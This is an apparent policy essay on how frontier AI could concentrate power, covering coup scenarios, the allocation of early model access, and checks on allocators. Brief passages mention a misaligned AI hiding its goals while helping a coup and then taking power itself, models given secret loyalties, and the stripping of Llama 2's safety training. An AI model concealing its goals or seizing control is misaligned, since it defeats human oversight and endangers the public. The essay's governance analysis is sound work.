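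*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the remaining bottlenecks structural and doubts that a company can avoid them by using its models internally. It also notes that developers have a strong incentive to get their systems adopted across the economy. Stix and colleagues expect that incentive to weaken, because a company might eventually earn far more by using its best system than by selling it. In 2026 the incentive to sell still looked strong. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April but released a version of its successor in June, and OpenAI objected to making the limited preview of GPT-5.6 a permanent arrangement.

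Anthropic's own forecast falls between these views. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company thinks progress is unlikely to stall and sees itself on a path where AI makes research much more efficient but people still choose the direction. That path could also concentrate power, because a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

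### A ruler who needs fewer supporters

In selectorate theory, the number of supporters a leader needs largely determines how the leader treats everyone else. Automation could reduce that number. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Whoever runs a project that size has to persuade most of the workers that the work is acceptable, or at least worth the pay, but would not have to persuade an AI workforce.

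The earlier example of a leader with a budget of 1,200 shows what could follow. The leader could spend it on a public good worth 5 to each resident or divide it among the coalition. If the leader needs a coalition of 600 officers and officials, dividing the money would give each of them only 2, so they would prefer the public good. If AI takes over the work of 540 of them, the other 60 could get 20 each, and the leader could keep power by paying them instead of funding the public good.

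Automation could also shift most of a government's revenue from taxes on people's work to AI companies. The government would then be more like one that lives on oil, which can suppress its citizens without losing most of its income.

Early access would be a convenient way to reward the supporters who remain. A ruler could give a general or a minister a better AI system than their rivals have, and withdraw it at the first sign of disloyalty. In the standard model, supporters fear that the ruler will replace them with other people. A ruler with capable enough AI could also replace them with software, so even a poorly rewarded supporter might be afraid to desert.

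Forethought warns that a ruler who takes power in a coup could later use AI to replace even the closest allies. This threat could make the coup harder to start, because an ally who expects to be replaced has good reason to refuse at the beginning, while the ruler still needs help. A promise of future access would not remove the fear, because the ruler could break it. The ally might instead demand a copy of the model's weights or control of a data centre. Either would give the ally some independent power, so the ruler would have to share control.

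The remaining coalition would also include people who matter little in older accounts of dictatorship. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia accounted for 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in early 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of the computing capacity for AI. A ruler could seize the data centres on his own territory, but would still need new chips and people to run the centres. Selectorate theory assumes that supporters are interchangeable, which fits this coalition poorly because a single chipmaker might be able to block the plan.

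### Objections to the coup argument

The record of 2026 suggests that rivals usually catch up within months. A group with a four-month lead would have to plan and carry out a coup before others had similar tools to detect it. Forethought replies that a few months could be an enormous gap once AI research accelerates. That is true only if research does accelerate, and so far the evidence that it will is weak.

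Competition between developers also protects less against a government than against a company. If five companies have equally good models, none of their chief executives has exclusive access. But a president who could compel all five to supply the government first, and to delay everyone else, would have exclusive access. In June 2026 the Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut down two models within hours, and OpenAI waited for the government's approval before releasing one of its own. These cases show that a government can influence rival developers at the same time, though neither involved a seizure of power.

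Another objection is that seizing power by force still requires weapons and people, which access to a model doesn't provide. Most of the routes to a military coup that Forethought describes work only after an army has replaced many of its soldiers with machines. The exception is a secret build-up of new weapons, which would require factories and robots that can work without people. Until one of these conditions exists, a plotter has to persuade soldiers to take part. I found no reply from Forethought that removes this obstacle for present-day systems, though it argues that military competition will push armies to automate.

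AI could still help leaders seize power by older methods. A head of state who got better advice from AI on law, campaigning and propaganda than anyone else could gradually weaken the courts and the opposition. This is probably the more immediate danger, because it doesn't require robots and the leader already holds office.

People who want to prevent exclusive access usually propose giving more people access, but this creates other risks. When Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, it prevented any small group from monopolising that level of hacking ability, but it also gave that ability to criminals. Forethought accepts that some capabilities are too dangerous to publish. It thinks several independent bodies should have them, because it considers the risk of a coup greatest when there is only one holder.

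Some people go further and argue that central control could prevent worse outcomes. 80,000 Hours lists the main reasons: a sole developer would have no competitor pressing it to neglect safety, fewer people could misuse AI to make biological weapons, and great powers would be less likely to go to war if one country held all the power. But governments and companies that expected one winner might take more risks to avoid losing. 80,000 Hours can't tell whether concentrated power would reduce the other dangers of AI overall.

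That judgment seems fair, but the two sides disagree less than it appears. A single project could restrict what criminals can do and still let legislators, courts and outside auditors examine its models. The argument for central control is a reason to have few developers, but not a reason to let one person command the system unobserved.

80,000 Hours suggests that plotters may also hesitate to use an AI system for a coup if they doubt they can control it, since it might turn on them. This would deter only those who recognised the danger. Forethought notes that a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, could hide its goals and help with the coup until it was ready to take power itself.

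### How Mythos changed the discussion

Forethought's coup scenario, in which a small group hacks an automated army, had seemed remote to some writers on AI governance until Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Because the model could find and exploit flaws on its own, they thought a smaller and less expert group might now be able to disrupt important systems at a critical moment. They approved of Project Glasswing because it helped defenders repair those systems first. But they also saw a more immediate problem than a model carrying out a coup, because one private company was deciding which institutions could use the best tools to protect themselves.

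Mythos is good evidence that hacking ability can improve suddenly and that a developer may keep it from the public, but much weaker evidence that a coup is near. Someone who shuts down a power grid during a disputed election can cause chaos but still needs soldiers or officials who will accept new orders. The capability also spread to other developers within six months, according to Anthropic.

Stead and Hobbs called Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a "warning shot" for the risks of concentrated power. Both sides had concerns that resemble Forethought's. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, which could reduce a government's dependence on human soldiers and officials. The Pentagon feared that the company could change a military system through updates, a fear that a general worried about secret loyalties would share.

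Either the developer or the president could abuse control over a military AI system. If the developer has the final say over what the system will do, its executives gain power over the army, but if the president does, the system can no longer refuse an illegal order. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that government oversight of AI companies could prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so.

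### Economic and political concentration without a coup

A small group could also become dominant without overthrowing anyone. Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration as a situation in which AI gives one actor or a small group enough power to severely disempower most people, in a way nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. This definition excludes a coup that collapses after a month, and a company that becomes enormously rich but leaves people's rights and livelihoods intact.

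80,000 Hours separates seizures of power from two slower processes. In one, economic growth makes a company or country so wealthy that it can influence governments or ignore them. In the extreme case, it produces more than the rest of the world combined. This would take longer than a short head start allows. Suppose a company produces 1 percent of the world's output, which is more than any company does today, and grows by 30 percent a year while everyone else grows by 3 percent. It would need about 20 years to produce half the world's output, and would have to hold off competitors and regulators throughout.

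A company could gain political influence long before then. If a government got most of its revenue from a few AI companies, ministers would be reluctant to regulate them, even if elections were free and no one broke the law. Companies that depended on a particular model might also avoid criticising its developer. The lobbying for places in Project Glasswing reflected a mild form of this dependence, and the applicants could still turn to OpenAI and others.

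The other slow process affects what people know. Someone who relies on an AI adviser for news and political analysis may not notice that its answers favour the company that made it. The developer might create this bias deliberately or by accident in training. People with better models could check the answers, but if only the developer and a few officials had those models, they would have little reason to publish what they found. 80,000 Hours calls this the least studied of the three processes. It doubts that distorted information alone would lead to extreme concentration, but thinks it could stop people from recognising the other two in time to resist them.

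## Proposed rules for allocating early access

Proposals address both who should get early access and how to stop the allocator from abusing its position. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) warned that careless release could create new dangers, that overly strict rules could centralise power, and that developers had no clear guidance on managing access. Developers have since written entry requirements for their verification programmes, but these don't help an allocator choose among qualified applicants when there are too few places.

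### Eight criteria for choosing recipients

An allocator could give access first to the applicants that would prevent the most harm. This rule fits the reason developers usually give for early access, and repairs to shared software also protect people who never use the model. But nobody can measure harm that hasn't happened, so an allocator can adjust its estimates to suit the applicants it prefers. The rule would also put the largest organisations first nearly every time.

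Trustworthiness matters because one careless recipient can leak the model and put everyone else at risk. The criterion is also easy to abuse, because an allocator can reject a critic or a foreign applicant as a security risk and keep its evidence secret.

A third criterion is the ability to use the system well, since an organisation that can't repair the flaws it finds will mostly waste its early access. RUSI argues that the focus on closed models distracts from questions about human capacity and infrastructure. The objection to this criterion is that ability often reflects past wealth, and an allocator could raise an organisation's ability by sending engineers along with the model.

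Ranking by need would favour organisations with weak defences and no money to buy a substitute. They have the most to gain but are often the least able to use a new model. Favouring weak defences also gives applicants less reason to invest in their own security.

Selling early access to the highest bidders leaves little room for favours and raises money for more computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has proposed an auction system for advanced AI. *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the proposal because it guarantees nobody access. A hospital can't outbid a bank, however many patients are at risk, and a company may pay extra just to keep its competitors from getting a place.

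Equal shares prevent the allocator from trading access for political support. But they can spread computing capacity so thinly that nobody can finish a large job, and each additional recipient increases the risk that the model will leak.

Under reciprocity, the allocator would reward applicants that have contributed something, such as free software or the results of safety tests. This encourages people to share their work. Reciprocity is also the criterion closest to patronage, because the allocator decides what counts as a contribution and could include political support.

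If early access were allocated by an honest lottery, lobbying could not affect who received it. Researchers could also compare winners and losers fairly, which no allocator made possible in 2026. But a lottery ignores real differences between applicants, so it works best when their claims are about equally strong.

### Ten places and fifty applicants

Suppose an allocator has ten places and 50 applicants: ten each of large banks, regional hospitals, open-source maintainers, ministries from allied countries, and start-ups that sell scheduling apps. Applicants of the same kind are alike, so the table gives invented figures for one of each.

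| Applicant | People who rely on its software | Share of serious flaws it could repair before general release | Security checks passed, out of ten | Yearly security budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | 40 million | 80% | 9 | $200 million |
| Regional hospital | 300,000 | 5% | 4 | $200,000 |
| Open-source maintainer | 200 million | 10% | 5 | $0 |
| Allied ministry | 10 million | 50% | 8 | $20 million |
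| Start-up | 50,000 | 90% | 6 | $300,000 |

Multiplying the first two figures gives a rough score for harm prevented. The bank scores 32 million, the maintainer 20 million, the ministry 5 million, the start-up 45,000 and the hospital 15,000. For reciprocity, suppose the maintainer gives its code away, the ministry tests models for the developer, and the bank shares data about attacks.

| Criterion | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
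|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Bank | Maintainer | Ministry | Start-up | Hospital |
| Trustworthiness (checks passed) | Bank | Ministry | Start-up | Maintainer | Hospital |
| Ability (share repaired) | Start-up | Bank | Ministry | Maintainer | Hospital |
| Need (smallest budget) | Maintainer | Hospital | Start-up | Ministry | Bank |
| Payment (largest budget) | Bank | Ministry | Start-up | Hospital | Maintainer |
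| Reciprocity | Maintainer | Ministry | Bank | Start-up and hospital tie | – |

Because there are ten applicants of each kind, whichever kind comes first takes every place, and the hospitals never get one. But banks use much of the same software, so the tenth bank would probably add less protection than the first, and a mixed list might prevent more harm than a list of ten banks.

Under equal shares, each applicant would get a fifth of a place. If scanning a bank's code takes three months with a full place, it would take 15 months with a fifth of one, longer than most head starts last. A lottery would give each applicant a one-in-five chance of a place, with about an 8 percent risk that no hospital would win one.

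Small choices by the allocator can change who gets access. Sending engineers who doubled a maintainer's repairs to 20 percent would raise the maintainer's score to 40 million and put maintainers ahead of the banks. But requiring applicants to pass six checks first would exclude every maintainer and hospital, however the allocator ranked the remaining applicants. Anyone reviewing an allocation should examine the entry requirements as closely as the ranking.

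### Differential access for defenders

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the most detailed scheme for cybersecurity ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) defines differential access as shaping who can use advanced hacking capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches:

- Promote Access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer encourages wide use and may publish the weights.
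- Manage Access, for medium-risk capabilities. The developer sorts users into tiers and gives trusted defenders more than the public gets.
- Deny by Default, for capabilities that could, for example, give a small criminal group the power of a state. Only a few defenders get access.

Even under the strictest approach, some defenders should benefit. Otherwise, defenders who had never used anything like the model would be unprepared if an attacker stole it or built a similar one. The institute calls this danger an "offensive overhang".

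The developer first rates the model's skills in each area from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The model's overall rating is its highest score, so a model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another is rated 5. The developer then sets a specific goal and assesses each possible recipient on maturity, meaning how safely and effectively it could use the model, and on criticality, meaning how much depends on that recipient.

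Priority goes to applicants that are both critical and highly skilled, such as makers of operating systems, and to critical organisations that lack the skills to use the model alone. Skilled outsiders who are less critical, such as independent security researchers, come next. They would also be among the first to lose access if a new model were much more dangerous, because a developer would struggle to oversee so many of them.

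In the example above, the bank would do well on both measures. The hospital is critical but lacks maturity, so the institute would probably help it through the companies that supply and protect its systems. The maintainer is harder to place because they work alone, like an independent researcher, but 200 million people rely on their code.

The institute sketches four schemes:

- Many security vendors and start-ups get early access to build products for critical infrastructure.
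- Vetted researchers get permission to do work that the model refuses to do for others, much as in the verification programmes of 2026.
- A small group of major companies uses the model to repair its own products, as in Project Glasswing.
- The model's owner keeps it but uses it to test other organisations' defences.

The last scheme could help an organisation without the staff to run the model, but that organisation would have to let the owner into its systems. If the owner were an intelligence agency, it might also keep some flaws secret for its own use. The NSA kept one flaw secret and exploited it from 2012 or earlier until 2017.

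Developers could also agree to give major software makers 90 days to search their own products for flaws before a wider release. Ninety days would suit companies with plenty of engineers but looks too short for volunteers, who had fixed only 12 percent of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by November.

Some defenders need early access less than the scheme implies. The institute lists five attacks on critical infrastructure and finds that the main problem in each was bad settings rather than software flaws. The attackers who disrupted Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity. A utility with problems like that may gain more from an ordinary model and someone to act on its advice than from early access.

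The institute admits that tiers could widen the gap between rich and poor defenders. It also warns of competition problems but says they are beyond its authors' expertise. Its scheme is better at ranking defenders than at controlling the company that grants access. The institute suggests that the company set up a review body of lawyers, alignment staff and security experts, but these people would presumably answer to the company whose choices they review.

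### Narrower access as capability rises

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) applies a similar idea to all AI systems and proposes three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users, and their developers could publish the weights. Systems for research and development would require more identification and monitoring as they became more capable. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with full records of use, and nobody could download them.

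Four indicators determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of its intended use and demonstrated safety. Each indicator gives a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one counts:

*tier = max(capability tier, autonomy tier, consequence tier, usage and safety tier)*

A tutoring program with modest abilities might be in Tier 1 for capability and intended use, but if it can act for weeks without supervision and spend a school's money, its autonomy would put it in Tier 3.

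Toh and Jain also set a limit on how widely any system may be available. If X is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for unrestricted anonymous downloads, then:

*X ≤ B(capability, autonomy, consequence, safety)*

The limit B stays constant or falls as capability, autonomy or possible consequences increase, and stays constant or rises as demonstrated safety improves. It reaches zero at a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system. Toh and Jain give no numerical values for B, so two regulators could accept the formula and still disagree about a particular model.

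Their main reason for keeping frontier weights private is that safety tests of a published model are a poor guide to how modified copies will behave. They cite researchers who removed the safety training from one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The model helps decide which systems need restrictions, but not who should get access first. All ten places in the example would be for a Tier 3 system. Toh and Jain would consider legitimate need, responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse, but they don't say how to weigh a careful bank against a hospital with a greater need for access.

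Toh and Jain concede that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability, and that some developers will publish weights anyway. The first problem is more serious, because their principle gives the most powerful systems to the fewest people, while Forethought wants several independent bodies to have any capability that could help someone seize power. The two positions are compatible only if the vetted users include legislators and auditors. Toh and Jain do require access for auditors in the upper two tiers.

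### A research commons

Others want to make researchers less dependent on developers. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do advanced work only if a private company lets them. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski complains that the company thought it was entitled to make that decision.

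One proposal is a research commons, a shared institution that would give academic and independent researchers access to frontier models, large amounts of computing capacity and technical staff. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. If the commons relied on models hosted by Anthropic or OpenAI, those companies could still cut off its access, so it would also need models of its own.

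Konwinski compares this with the early internet, whose open protocols let people build new services without asking permission. The comparison is imperfect because copying a protocol takes almost no resources, while every user of a computing cluster leaves less capacity for others. The commons would therefore also have to choose among researchers. Konwinski accepts that it couldn't match the budgets of the largest developers, but he hopes scarcity would lead researchers to new methods that those developers overlook.

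Existing academic programmes show which rules a commons might neglect. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) used AI-assisted coding to analyse the public terms of ten programmes. Nine stated who was eligible, but six didn't say how long access lasted and seven reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda also found that a researcher who wins access may still need the university's authorisation to use it.

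### Guaranteed public access

Frazier proposes a "Token Floor", a monthly allowance of tokens that everyone in the United States could use on any certified model. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would buy the tokens in bulk from certified companies. The money would come from a charge on large developers or from the existing fund that subsidises telephone and broadband access.

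A cash allowance of $10 a month for 340 million people would cost about $41 billion a year. It would give people plenty of use of older models but very little of the newest. Mozilla put the price of GPT-4-level performance at about $0.40 per million tokens, so $10 would buy about 25 million tokens. Glasswing members paid $125 per million tokens for text written by Mythos Preview, and at that price $10 would buy 80,000.

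Sam Altman has suggested instead giving every citizen a monthly share of the computing capacity for a future model, GPT-7. This could keep pace with the frontier better than a fixed sum of money, but Frazier objects that it would leave one private company in control. Frazier's own plan would let people switch providers, but the government would still decide which providers to certify and could leave out a developer it was quarrelling with.

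Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Inequality* why a basic allowance would not make people equal. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and distinguish whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. A landlord with a thousand premium agents has an advantage over a tenant with one free agent, even though both have access. They suggest "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to agents good enough to make a real difference. They leave open whether the government should run such agents or subsidise private ones, and they warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition.

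None of these schemes would do much about the first weeks after a launch, when only chosen users have the model. But they could make patronage harder, because an official can't easily threaten to withdraw something that everyone receives by right.

### Developer, government or independent body

Developers know their models and can act within hours, which is the best reason to leave the choice to them. They can also watch how recipients use a model and close an account if something goes wrong. Since there are several developers, an applicant turned down by one can try another. The developers' main weakness is that they have investors, customers and competing products of their own.

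A government has secret threat information that companies lack, it can make rival developers follow the same rules, and voters can remove it. In July 2026, Constantin described power over access as shifting from technology companies to the Trump administration (*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). The Center for American Progress wrote that the clearance of GPT-5.6 formalised government approval for the public release of frontier models.

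The best argument against government control also comes from the events of June. War on the Rocks criticises emergency export controls and closed-door pressure as opaque, unpredictable and vulnerable to politics. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, by the blogger Zvi, includes the objection that such controls slow only the release of models. Developers keep training new ones, so the gap between what their staff can use and what the public can use widens. To avoid this, a government would have to regulate internal use as well.

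An independent body would not sell models or depend on votes. It could hold applicants to the same standard whichever developer they approached, and publish the reasons for its decisions. War on the Rocks proposes a security review agency established by law. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory evaluation before release, first access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure, and decisions that expire and can be reversed. Toh and Jain would have national AI safety institutes and an international standards body define the tiers.

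*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a reported industry plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body would have money and expertise, but if the large developers controlled it, they could write requirements that smaller rivals couldn't meet.

An independent allocator is also of little use unless it controls the supply, as COVAX's experience with vaccines showed. An AI allocator would need a law requiring developers to follow its decisions, and the politicians who passed that law could later weaken it or appoint their allies to the allocator.

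The best arrangement probably divides the work of allocating early access. Developers could verify applicants and monitor their use, an independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals, and the government could supply information about threats and order short suspensions. A corrupt institution would then need help from at least one of the others to misallocate access.

### Checks on whoever decides

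Several checks could work with any of these allocators. A few existed in part by December 2026.

| Check | Abuse it would make harder | How an allocator could evade it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a reason after choosing a favourite | Write the criteria to fit the favourite | In place for verification programmes, but not for the Mythos 5 list of 26 June or the GPT-5.6 preview |
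| Published recipient lists | Secretly rewarding investors or donors | Give favourites access through a listed supplier | Partial: Anthropic named 11 Glasswing partners |
| Time limits | Turning a head start into a lasting privilege | Keep renewing the limit, or release a weaker public version | A 30-day limit on early government access, under a voluntary scheme; no general limit for partners |
| Appeals | Refusing or removing a critic | Delay the decision until the head start is over | Applicants can reapply to Anthropic, but no independent body hears appeals |
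| Same access for legislatures, courts and auditors as for the executive | Using a model that nobody else can examine | Give them a weaker version or limit whom they can question | Partial for auditors and the EU's AI Office |
| No single person able to grant or revoke | Personal favours and revenge | Appoint a compliant second person | Joint review of new applicants to Anthropic's top tier |

The rules can be public even when details of dangerous capabilities are kept secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep their hacking tests classified but publish a simple screening rule, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review. An allocator worried that naming recipients would expose them to hackers could likewise publish the names after a delay.

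Time limits work best if access widens automatically when they expire, unless the allocator gives a reason to wait. Appeals have to be fast. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, so a company that won its appeal after a month would have had no early access.

Forethought proposes that how widely an AI capability is shared should depend on the capability. Officials securing critical systems would get hacking tools first, overseen by several other parties. Employees and auditors would share the systems used for AI research, so that nobody could give an AI a secret loyalty that the others couldn't detect. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone or, failing that, to representatives of all political parties. These rules would stop a president from having a better AI adviser than every opponent. They wouldn't help much if the president had far more computing capacity, so Forethought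 also wants outsiders to know who is using AI, for what and how much.

By December, no public agreement gave Congress or the courts the same access as the executive. In Europe, the AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August. Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that the office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But developers don't have to disclose many of the judgments behind their safety claims, such as when they decided to stop testing.

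American auditors depend on what developers allow. In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. In November, the company signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can see internal material such as source code and training data, depending on the assessment. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve a team's members and choose which employees the team may interview.

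Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards existed yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The terms do give Apollo some protection. A rule quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

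These assessments concern how models behave and how well safeguards work. An auditor looking for favouritism in early access would instead need the applications, refusals and draft recipient lists.

The rule against one person deciding alone is the furthest from standard practice. Neither the Commerce Department's June controls nor Anthropic's power to withdraw access depended on approval from another body. Requiring two approvals for every withdrawal could be dangerous if a member with early access had just leaked the model. *Asymmetry by Design* proposes letting a company suspend access at once while a committee reviews the case. The suspension should end automatically unless the committee confirms it, and the person who ordered it should not be able to dismiss the committee's members.
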